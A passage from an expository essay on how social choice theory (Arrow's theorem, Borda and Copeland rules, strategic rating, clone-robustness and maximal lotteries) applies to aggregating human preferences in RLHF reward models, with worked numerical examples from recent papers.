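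The cycle depends on each user caring about what the other hears. If they cared only about their own replies, a model that adapts to its user could satisfy both by swearing only at user 2. Sen's theorem therefore shows that one model must fail someone only if the model has to treat everyone identically or its users have preferences about each other's replies. Mishra's own example, in which two raters rank three statements about a political party, doesn't produce the conflict, because the order derived from the raters' rights also respects the only preference they share.

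Dai and Fleisig question how directly results about elections apply to RLHF, because each rater sees only a few of the possible answers and developers evaluate a reward model by how well it generalises to the rest. These differences make Arrow's conditions harder to state, but most of the differences don't remove the conflict between the conditions.

Using partial data, for instance, does not avoid the theorem, because a method that works on any dataset must also work on complete rankings of three answers, where the theorem applies. Missing comparisons can even make a reward model violate unanimity. Suppose one rater ranks the answers C-A-B and another ranks them A-B-C, so both prefer A to B. If the developer asks the first rater only about A and C, and the second only about B and C, the data show C preferred to A and B preferred to C. A reward model fitted to these data ranks the answers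 B-C-A, which places B above A even though both raters prefer A.

Dai and Fleisig restate the axioms to cover unseen answers. Under their version of unanimity, if every rater in the population would score one answer above another by more than some margin, the reward model must do so too, even if nobody compared the two answers in training. They assume that each rater's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. This limits the rankings raters can have, but not always enough to prevent majority cycles. When answers differ in only one feature, every rater with a preference ranks them from one end to the other, so majorities can't cycle. With two features, three answers that don't lie on a straight line can be ranked in any of the six possible orders, so Condorcet's cycle can occur again.

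Their version of the Condorcet condition also replaces the count of raters who prefer each answer with the average difference in raters' scores, which they describe as capturing majority preference. But if two raters prefer a by one point and a third prefers b by three, the average favours b although the majority prefers a.

Conitzer and colleagues raise the option of choosing a probability distribution over answers, which makes a more fundamental difference. Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so it does not apply to a rule that outputs probabilities.

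### Ways round the theorem

If raters' preferences have enough in common, majority voting satisfies all the other conditions. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences. Suppose five raters compare explanations of a diagnosis that are 50, 150, 400 and 1,000 words long. Two raters like the 50-word explanation best, and each longer one is the favourite of one rater. Every rater likes explanations less as they get longer or shorter than their favourite. The 150-word explanation beats the 50-word one by three votes to two, because the three raters with longer favourites prefer it. It also beats both longer explanations, because the three raters whose favourites are 150 words or shorter prefer it. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, although only one rater ranks it first.

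Suppose each voter has a favourite answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, majority votes always produce a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. Condorcet's cycle can't arise because each of its three answers is someone's last choice, and none of these voters would rank the middle of three lengths last.

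The drawback is that the rule no longer works for every set of rankings. The pattern breaks if a rater prefers both a very short explanation and an exhaustive one to anything in between, or if answers differ in frankness as well as length. Discussion might bring preferences closer to a single dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence consistent with this from polls taken before and after group deliberation, but says more research is needed.

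Another way is to allow any ranking but weaken independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the general lesson of work on Arrow's theorem: a rule for rankings that avoids dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes must let preferences about other options affect how it ranks a pair. Relaxing transitivity helps much less. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only strict preferences have to be transitive, the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions give power to a fixed group whose members can each block a collective preference.

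Giving up independence may be less of a loss than it sounds. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that the preferences it excludes can be relevant in the ordinary sense, as when a third candidate is on the ballot. In the five-rater example, ranking C between B and A suggests a stronger preference for B over A than ranking C below both. Borda's rule uses this information, but it is a crude measure of strength because it depends on which other answers the policy happened to write. Some rules that violate independence also discard too much information. If 34% of raters rank the answers A-B-C, 33% rank them B-C-A and 33% rank them C-B-A, counting only first places makes A the winner, although 66% of raters prefer both B and C to A.

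A third approach is to choose at random. A random dictatorship picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite answer. Every rater has a chance to prevail, but the same prompt can get different replies, and a good compromise never appears if it is nobody's favourite. Another random rule, the maximal lottery, uses a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes this rule for language models.

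A random dictatorship can also perform very badly when preferences differ in strength. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that there is no fixed limit on how far its total welfare can fall below the best possible. In the worst case, a few people care intensely about something, a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, and the majority nearly always gets its way. They didn't find this pattern in their four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, and the welfare loss was limited. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot replies did worse than if a coin had decided each choice. This was also true under pooled RLHF and the rule that maximised total welfare.

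The remaining way to avoid the impossibility is to collect scores that mean the same thing for every rater. Adding them up then satisfies Arrow's other conditions, restated for scores. Sen showed that the impossibility remains if one rater's scores can't be compared with another's.

### Raters who misreport their preferences

All these rules assume that raters report their true preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows why they might not. It covers rules that choose a single winner for every possible set of rankings, where at least three options can win. Under any such rule without a dictator, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. A rule that never creates this incentive is called strategyproof.

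The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of Borda's rule with fifteen voters and four options, which can stand for raters and answers. One rater's true ranking is B-A-C-D, six rank the answers A-C-D-B, and eight rank them C-A-B-D. An answer gets four points for each first place, down to one for each last place, so C beats A by 52 to 51. The first rater prefers A to C and can make A win by falsely submitting A-B-D-C, which gives A 52 points and C 51.

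Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, and so is choosing the median voter's favourite when preferences are single-peaked. In the diagnosis example, the rater who wants 1,000 words can't raise the median by asking for more, because 1,000 is already above it.

When an RLHF method adds up raters' rewards, a rater can gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example with two raters and two qualities, which we can call candour and warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on each quality, and the other scores 0.75 on candour and zero on warmth. The first rater cares only about candour and the second only about warmth. If both report honestly, the first answer has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like candour, the totals become 0.5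 and 0.75, and the second answer wins. The first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

Preventing strategic voting completely can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat RLHF as an election and apply results on strategic voting to show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or a tenth with ten raters.

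They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's feature weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. A rater who already gives candour more than the median weight gains nothing by exaggerating. As raters supply more comparisons, the possible benefit of lying shrinks, provided each rater's data cover the whole range of possible policies. The method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that the policy can adjust each feature independently. The independence assumption fails in the two-answer example, where more candour means less warmth, and would often fail for real answers, since a more complete explanation is usually longer. The method approaches the best average reward only if the median weights approach the average weights as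 the number of raters grows, which a minority with unusually strong preferences could prevent.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes charging raters in a way that makes honesty their best strategy. Each rater reports a probability distribution over the possible answers. The scheme assumes that raters want the combined distribution to be close to their own and trade this off against the charge at a fixed rate. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A rater with a political aim might also be willing to pay the charge.

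Under some conditions, ordinary RLHF may already discourage raters from lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF gives each person the same expected welfare as picking a rater at random for each prompt and following that rater's choice. If raters' choices contain no random error, this makes honesty their best strategy. In the example about candour and warmth, such a model would give each answer half the time, and neither rater could gain by exaggerating. The result assumes that preferences are weighted sums of known features, that training prompts resemble those in use, and that the model samples its answers with the probabilities fitted to the raters' choices. Strong optimisation breaks the last assumption, as when it turned a seven-to-three split into odds of 69 to one.

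Dai and Fleisig consider strategic attempts by raters to manipulate training less pressing when there are very many possible answers and the output is a scoring rule rather than a winner. They cite work by Moritz Hardt and colleagues in which about 10% of participants had to coordinate to change a simple classifier substantially. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are probably more common problems. This seems right for paid raters who will never use the model. It is less reassuring when developers train on feedback from users, since an organised group of users may care a great deal about what the model says on a political question.

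## The view that standard pairwise reward modelling is good enough

A developer could accept that every voting rule has faults and still see no reason to change the usual method, which pools everyone's pairwise comparisons and fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to them. Many successful chatbots were trained this way. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats that success as a puzzle, because the method violates most of the conditions that social choice theorists set for a voting rule. The case for keeping the method depends on which voting rule it applies, how serious that rule's faults are, and whether real reward models follow the rule.

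### The voting rule inside the fit

Suppose that raters have compared every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, and that the reward model is free to give each answer any reward at all. Let s(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b, and let q(a, b) = 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) be the share that the rewards predict. The fit minimises

loss = −Σ s(a, b) log q(a, b), summed over all ordered pairs of different answers.

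As in the single update worked through earlier, a rater who prefers a to b pulls r(a) up by 1 − q(a, b), and a rater who prefers b pulls it down by q(a, b). The net upward pull from the comparison with b is therefore

s(a, b)(1 − q(a, b)) − (1 − s(a, b)) q(a, b) = s(a, b) − q(a, b).

At the minimum, the pulls on each reward cancel out:

Σ s(a, b) = Σ q(a, b), summed over every answer b other than a.

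The left-hand side is a's Borda score, the sum of its vote shares against each of the other answers. The fitted rewards therefore predict every answer's Borda score exactly, even when their predictions of the individual shares are wrong.

A higher Borda score also means a higher reward. Adding one half to both sides, as if a had tied with itself, turns the right-hand side into F(r(a)), where F(t) = Σ 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − t)) and the sum runs over all the answers, including a. F is the same function for every answer and rises with t, so an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda's rule.

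The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found the balance between actual and predicted wins in the 1920s, and Halpern and colleagues trace several later rediscoveries. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for RLHF and extended it to any influence on the judgements that is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which criterion they had in mind. They also added a small penalty on large rewards, because the loss sometimes has no minimum without one. The penalty doesn't affect the order.

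The assumption of equal numbers of comparisons matters more. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that when some pairs get many more comparisons than others, the fitted model can contradict the majority preferences, even if those preferences are consistent with each other.

### Five raters and three answers

In the earlier example, three of the five raters rank the answers A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. A gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, so its Borda score is 1.2. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for a score of 1.4. C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, for a score of 0.4. B therefore receives the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the other answers.

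Solving the balance equations with C's reward set to zero gives rewards of 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These rewards fit the votes as follows.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Share the rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The two predictions for A are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions, so its total is still 1.2. But the reward model now predicts that most raters prefer B to A. If the developer removed C from the data, only the three-to-two vote between A and B would remain, and A would lead by log 1.5, or 0.41.

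The result also depends on how often C appears. Developers usually draw the answers for comparison from a model, which produces some answers more often than others. An answer's Borda score is then its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, as Halpern and colleagues explain. In this example, B gets the higher reward if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn, and A gets it if C makes up less.

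This favours the standard method, because repeated rounds of data collection can correct the error in this example. Suppose the starting model writes the three answers equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy writes B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With β = 5, it writes B 82% of the time, A 18% and C almost never. In both cases C's share falls below a fifth, so if the developer draws new pairs from the trained policy, collects new votes and fits the rewards again, A gets the highest reward. A developer who fits the reward model only once is left with B.

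### What Borda's rule has in its favour

Choosing B is not obviously an error, since B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of two raters in five. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring breadth of acceptability, meaning that it picks an answer no group strongly objects to over one with a narrow majority behind it. That may be a sensible policy for a company with millions of users. The usual complaint is that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

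However, the same votes also have a less favourable explanation. If C is rambling and rude, the two raters who rank A below it must dislike A a good deal, and B is a real compromise. But C might instead be a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Everyone would then prefer B to C, and the two raters who prefer B to A might well prefer the misspelt copy to A too. B would win only because the model happened to produce a near-copy of it. The reward model gets identical data in both cases.

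The votes also don't measure how much is at stake for each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. If 80% of users each gain 1 point from the omission and the other 20% each lose 10, the average user is 1.2 points worse off, but the omission wins the vote by four to one. Almost any rule based on votes alone would make the same choice, so this is an objection to pairwise comparisons in general rather than to Borda's rule.

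Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the pairwise comparisons but train the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range can reveal hidden disagreement. They tested this on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether the model refused harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without data on which raters had used which criterion. When the researchers also penalised answers with a wide range of scores, the reward model much less often preferred answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The method helps with answers that divide raters sharply, but it doesn't settle whose view should prevail.

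Borda's rule also satisfies unanimity. If every rater prefers x to y, then every rater who prefers y to a third answer z also prefers x to z. So x does at least as well as y against every other answer and beats y, which gives x the higher score.

Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly for later optimisation. The Bradley–Terry model can do this even if its rewards are a stretched or compressed version of the true ones. Sun concludes that Bradley–Terry is adequate but not essential, and that an ordinary yes-or-no classifier could replace it.

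This argument is persuasive when a developer uses the rewards only to pick the best of several answers. It is less persuasive when the policy is trained with a penalty for drifting, because the size of each reward gap then determines how much more often the policy writes the better answer. The argument also assumes that there is a true reward, whose order the model can get right or wrong. That assumption fits the question about why summer is hot better than the one about caring for a father with dementia.

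### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues offer a more surprising defence, based on how developers collect data. Labelling every pair of answers twice would double the cost, so they assume that each pair gets exactly one label and that different raters may label different pairs. They prove that the fitted rewards then respect majorities in two senses. An answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward, and if the labels together form a consistent ranking, the rewards reproduce it.

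Both results follow from the Borda identity. With one label per pair, every share is either 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score is simply the number of comparisons it won. Among n answers, one that won them all has a score of n − 1. Every other answer lost to it and can have at most n − 2. If the labels form a ranking, the scores run from n − 1 for the top answer down to zero for the bottom one. (No finite reward is high enough for an answer that always wins, so the proof needs the small penalty on large rewards here too.)

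The theorem is correct, but the "majority" in it is a single label. For each pair, it consists of whichever rater happened to do the labelling, and that rater may disagree with most of the population. Suppose a developer draws a new rater at random for each of the three pairs, from a population that divides in the same way as the five raters above. The possible results are:

| Labels collected | Probability | Highest reward |
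|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | A |
| B beats A and C | 0.4 × 1 = 40% | B |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | Three-way tie |

In every row, the fit is consistent with its labels. Yet it ranks B first more often than A, although a majority of the population prefers A to each of the other answers. The problem gets worse with more answers. If 60% of people prefer one answer to each of eight others, and a different rater labels each pair, the preferred answer has less than a 2% chance of winning all eight comparisons.

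A reward model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it generalises from one prompt to similar ones. Suppose a thousand prompts pose much the same choice between A, B and C, and each pair has one label per prompt. About 600 of the labels for A against B will then favour A. A model that treats these prompts alike will fit the share of labels favouring each response in a pair, rather than the individual labels. A, B and C win an average of 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 comparisons per prompt, which are again their Borda scores.

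When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, each rater ranked all the answers they were shown for a prompt, so no single ranking could contain a cycle. A reward model that learned each prompt separately would copy the ranking of whichever rater labelled it. If 60% of raters put answer A first, the model would put A first about 60% of the time. This is a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen rater decides the ranking for each prompt. Pooling similar prompts turns it back into Borda's rule.

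Xiao and colleagues themselves put little weight on the theorem. They call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets, and recommend a different method to developers who can afford several labels per pair.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

They recommend taking a majority vote on each pair first and then fitting the rewards to the winners. Every share again becomes 0 or 1, so an answer's score is the number of majority contests it wins. The Copeland rule ranks answers by this number. For the five raters, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Copeland rule puts it first. The rule also satisfies unanimity, and it reproduces the majority ranking whenever the majorities are consistent.

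Many developers already train on majority labels, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this switches the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's. This step, which looks like data cleaning, can therefore change which answer wins.

The main drawback of fitting to the majority label is that it discards the margins. B's five-to-nothing win over C now counts the same as A's three-to-two win over B, and a single changed vote can completely reverse a close contest. When the majorities are consistent, the gaps between rewards also depend on the penalty, or on when training stops, rather than on the raters. With two answers, an ordinary fit at β = 1 can make the policy's replies match the raters' split, but a fit to the majority label loses this match. Xiao and colleagues consider this kind of matching a minimal requirement for a model that produces a range of answers.

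Majority labels also need several raters per pair to be reliable. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, the majority of five randomly chosen raters favours A only 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 does so 85% of the time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more labels than developers usually collect.

### When rewards depend on fixed features

The Borda identity assumes that the reward model can give any answer any reward, but a real model can't, because all its rewards come from the same parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that this constraint can violate even unanimity, so that the model ranks one answer above another that every rater prefers.

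They study the simplest case, in which a language model turns each answer into a fixed list of numbers, called its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the reward model changes only the weights. Each rater also ranks answers by a weighted sum of the same features, so the reward model could represent any one rater's ranking perfectly.

The construction begins with three answers and adds a near-copy of each. In a version with convenient numbers, each answer has two features and is judged by three raters. Raters 1 and 2 score an answer by adding its features. Rater 3 cares only about the first feature and wants it to be low.

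| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score from raters 1 and 2 | Score from rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| X′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Y′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| Z′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three raters prefer Z′ to Z. Two raters rank X, Y and Z in that order and one ranks them in reverse, so every pair splits two to one. When the model is fitted to these three alone, the best rewards are evenly spaced, 0.47 apart. A weight of 0.47 on feature 1 and zero on feature 2 produces exactly this spacing.

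Adding the copies hardly changes the weights, which are now about 0.46 and 0.02. Twelve of the fifteen comparisons now involve answers that are far apart, and these dominate the fit. Z′ has slightly less of feature 1 than Z, so its reward is about 0.004 lower, even though all three raters prefer Z′. The loss on this comparison is 0.695, barely above the 0.693 for a tie. Correcting the order would require a larger weight on feature 2, which would change the reward gaps between the other answers and increase the loss there by more than it reduced the loss here.

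The fit also fails to reproduce the ranking that raters 1 and 2 share, although they are a majority and the model could represent that ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures can occur with a wide class of losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

In this example the failure does little harm, because the two answers are almost identical and get almost the same reward. The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Developers also often train the features along with the weights, which gives the reward model more freedom.

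More flexible reward models do not entirely remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can also fail when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features. The same is true of small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on their parameters. They conjecture that it is also true of transformers, the networks behind current language models, when the architecture is fixed. However, the counterexamples get larger as the model does. For polynomials of degree d, the counterexample uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 112 for degree ten, and again relies on two answers that are very close together. This suggests that large reward models will rarely make serious mistakes of this kind, though no one has measured how often they do.

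Hollender and Kraiczy apply the same mathematics to a model that developers train on a few written principles, treating each principle as a voter. Even if unanimity is too rare among human raters to matter, it will often occur in this setting, because one answer in a pair will often be both more helpful and less harmful. A reward model that ranked the less helpful and more toxic answer higher would be hard to defend.

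### Leximax Copeland

Majority labels only partly fix the problem. Ge and colleagues show that fitting weights to majority labels recovers the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. But they also prove that any rule that chooses weights using only the winner of each majority contest must sometimes violate unanimity.

Their alternative, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds a ranking from the top down. (Pareto optimality is another name for unanimity.) It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. At least one such ranking always exists, because each rater's own ranking qualifies. The procedure has three steps:

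1. Count the majority contests that each answer wins.
2. Put first the answer with the most wins among those that can come first in a permitted ranking.
3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on to the end.

In the six-answer example, ranking the answers by win count gives the order X, X′, Y, Y′, Z′, Z, with five wins for X and none for Z. Equal weights on the two features produce the same order, so the procedure returns it and puts Z′ above Z.

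Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies unanimity and reproduces the majority ranking whenever some choice of weights can produce it. The rule puts first any answer that most raters rank first, and a winning answer still wins if a rater moves it up their ranking. Computing the result means solving roughly one small linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, for each pair of answers.

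To use the rule, a developer needs to know the majority's choice on every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample, or inferring each rater's full ranking from a few comparisons. However, a single careless label could hide a unanimous preference. The rule also determines only the order of the answers. Many sets of weights produce the same order with different gaps between the rewards, and these gaps affect how a policy trains.

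### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write several versions of the same answer that differ slightly in wording or length. Borda's rule counts each version as a separate candidate. In the five-rater example, each extra copy of C adds 1 to B's score but only 0.6 to A's.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which adding an exact copy of one answer changes the winner. In its population, 64% of choices favour a over b, 64% favour b over c, and 55% favour c over a. If each answer also gets half a point for tying with itself, the Borda scores are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. When an exact copy of c is added, each answer's result against c counts twice. This raises a's score by 0.45 to 2.04 and b's by 0.64 to 2.14, so b overtakes a even though the copy adds no new information about either.

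In elections, a rule that avoids this problem is called independent of clones, a term that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the condition to reward models, where near-copies are more common than exact ones. They measure how far apart two answers are by the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. For any tolerance δ, however small, there must be a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one has two effects:

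- the new answer and the one it resembles get rewards within δ of each other;
- no existing answer's reward changes by more than δ.

The condition applies when the data contain enough comparisons to reflect the population's true shares. The standard fit fails this condition, as the example with a perfect copy shows.

Their remedy gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. The weight w(a) is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to a than to any other answer in the data. The loss weights each comparison between a and b by w(a)w(b). For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the data contains answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If an extra answer is added at (0.9, 1), close to the third corner, it gets a weight of 0.395 and the corner's weight falls to 0.025. Together these near-copies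 have a weight of 0.42, and the other two answers have 0.34 and 0.24. Under the new loss, the rewards rank answers by a weighted Borda score in which a group of near-copies counts for about as much as a single answer.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this satisfies their condition if each rater's reward changes smoothly with the embedding, so that raters split almost evenly between two nearly identical answers. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris written by the language model GPT-4o mini, which also played three types of rater who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions focused on romance got the highest average reward, but those focused on art did after the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, and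 say it is not evidence of how often near-copies distort real reward models.

The smoothness assumption can fail. If C is a copy of B with a spelling mistake, the two are very close, yet every rater prefers B. Suppose A has a weight of one half and B and C have a quarter each. Counting ties as before, B still wins, with a weighted score of 0.575 to A's 0.55. More serious exceptions are easy to find, since adding "not" to medical advice can reverse its meaning while barely changing the text. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method replaces detecting duplicates with deciding when two answers count as close.

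### Reweighting comparisons to protect unanimity

Hollender and Kraiczy also look to the data for a remedy, but they want to fix the failure of unanimity. In their analysis, each comparison has a direction and a length, given by the difference between the two answers' features. Comparisons that are long, or whose direction occurs often, have the most influence on the fit. The unanimous comparison between Z′ and Z has a length of about 0.02, while X and Y are 1 apart.

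They prove that unanimity holds again for rewards that are weighted sums of features if the feature differences between compared options have equal lengths and cover all directions equally, provided that at least two raters differ. The result also covers pairs that nobody compared. With such data and weights of a fixed overall size, each rater's loss depends only on the angle between the reward's weights and the rater's own. If the reward's weights contradict a unanimous preference, turning them towards it reduces their angle to every rater's weights, so the original weights can't have been the best.

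Real data will not be balanced in this way. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling every difference to length 1 before computing the loss. In the six-answer example, this alone makes the fit rank Z′ above Z. Balancing the directions is harder, and Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions or, if necessary, collecting more of them. They haven't tested this on a trained reward model. They also show that unanimity can fail when all directions are equally common but the lengths differ.

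Majorities can still lose under balanced data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. Suppose two groups of raters each have their own direction. If the reward strictly had to respect majorities, it would follow the first group entirely when that group made up 51% of raters, and the second entirely when the first group's share fell to 49%. A developer might prefer a reward somewhere between the two.

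The remedy for near-duplicates reduces the influence of a comparison between two very similar answers, whereas rescaling all differences to length 1 increases it. When the answers differ only in a comma, the raters' choice is mostly noise and should count for little. But the embeddings may be just as close when the answers differ in one digit of a drug dose, and that comparison may be the most important in the data.

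## The view that training should use pairwise preferences without a single score

The remedies in the last section all keep one reward per answer and change how developers compute it. Supporters of pairwise training would drop the reward altogether. No set of rewards can reproduce a Condorcet cycle. Even without a cycle, as in the five-rater example, fitted rewards can fail to match the votes, because two independent reward gaps have to account for three vote shares.

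The alternative is to train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and predicts what share of raters would prefer the first. The developer then trains the policy to win these comparisons. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give a second reason for this approach, which is that the share of raters who prefer A to B doesn't depend on how often C appears in the data, whereas the order of A's and B's rewards can. When data is limited, a preference model will still be less accurate on kinds of answer that rarely appear in it.

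If one answer beats all the others, the policy should write that one. In a cycle, no answer beats all the others, so this view needs another definition of the best policy.

### A lottery over answers

The definition starts from the majority margin of one answer over another:

M(x, y) = P(x beats y) − P(y beats x).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. The margins are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the full margin matrix is as follows.

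| Margin of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player names an answer without seeing the other's choice, and the second player pays the first the margin of the first player's answer over the second's. A player who always names A will lose to C, one who always names C will lose to B, and one who always names B will lose to A. The only safe strategy is to choose at random with the right probabilities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities whose expected margin is never negative, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists, and a computer can find it by linear programming.

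In the example, the lottery has to break even against each answer:

- against A: 0.6 p(C) = 0.2 p(B)
- against B: 0.2 p(A) = 0.4 p(C)
- against C: 0.4 p(B) = 0.6 p(A)

B must therefore be three times as likely as C, and A twice as likely as C, so the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. B is the most likely because A, the only answer that beats it, loses heavily to C.

A reward model trained on the same votes would rate B and C equally, with Borda scores of 1.1, and A lower, with 0.8. A policy strongly optimised against that model would write B half the time and C half the time. A rival that always wrote B would win 60% of raters' comparisons with that policy, whereas no rival can win more than 50% against the maximal lottery.

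(Raters who each hold a consistent ranking could not produce margins this large. Each could agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the shares could total at most 200%, and here they total 210%. Some raters must be inconsistent themselves, as an LLM judge may be. Halving every margin leaves the lottery unchanged and removes the problem.)

### What the rule guarantees

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. With the five raters, the policy always writes A.

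Under this rule, adding an exact duplicate of one answer also leaves the other answers' probabilities unchanged. In the three-answer cycle from Procaccia and colleagues, adding a copy of c changed the Borda winner from a to b. The maximal lottery for the original three answers gives a and c 42% each and b 15%. When the copy is added, a and b keep their shares, and c and its copy split c's 42%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the same rule to rankings of language models, so entering a second copy of a model takes probability only from the first.

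The protection is weaker for near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can shift the lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose 50.1% of raters prefer A to B, so the policy always writes A. Someone then improves one word of B, and the new version beats the old B and also beats A by 50.1% to 49.9%. The policy now always writes the new version. Any rule that follows narrow majorities will switch abruptly like this.

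*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) gives a more general argument for maximal lotteries, based on two conditions. The first is that if two separate groups of voters would each accept a particular lottery, the combined group should accept it too. The second is that adding variants of one option should not change any other option's probability, and the variants should divide that option's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. No deterministic rule can satisfy both conditions. Among rules that use chance and meet a few basic requirements, such as continuity, only maximal lotteries satisfy both. The first condition is characteristic of Borda's rule, and maximal lotteries also choose Condorcet winners, so Brandl and colleagues see the result as one possible resolution of the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

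The result can still depend on which other answers are available. Removing an answer that has zero probability changes nothing, but removing C from the cycle above raises A's probability from one third to one because A beats B, even though B had been more likely than A.

### Random replies

Many people would object to a chatbot that settles disagreements among raters by chance. Brandl and colleagues accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election, and think they are better suited to small, frequent group decisions, such as where to have lunch. A chatbot falls between these cases. It answers similar questions millions of times, so the random choices average out across users, but someone who asks once about a father's care gets just one randomly chosen answer.

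The rule uses chance sparingly. It randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, in which case a majority would prefer some other answer to any fixed choice. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of being chosen. A random dictatorship, by contrast, gives a chance to nearly every option that is somebody's favourite.

A maximal lottery does not choose replies in proportion to their support. If seven in ten raters prefer a blunt message to a flatmate over an apologetic one, the policy always writes the blunt one, whereas ordinary RLHF at β = 1 would write the apologetic one three times in ten. Munos and colleagues argue that their method reflects diverse preferences better than a reward model does, but their example has three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences form a cycle. In that example, the best policy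 under a reward model writes only one answer, and a tiny change in group sizes can switch it to another, while the lottery keeps giving each answer about a third of the time. With two answers and a narrow majority, such a change can switch the lottery entirely from one answer to the other.

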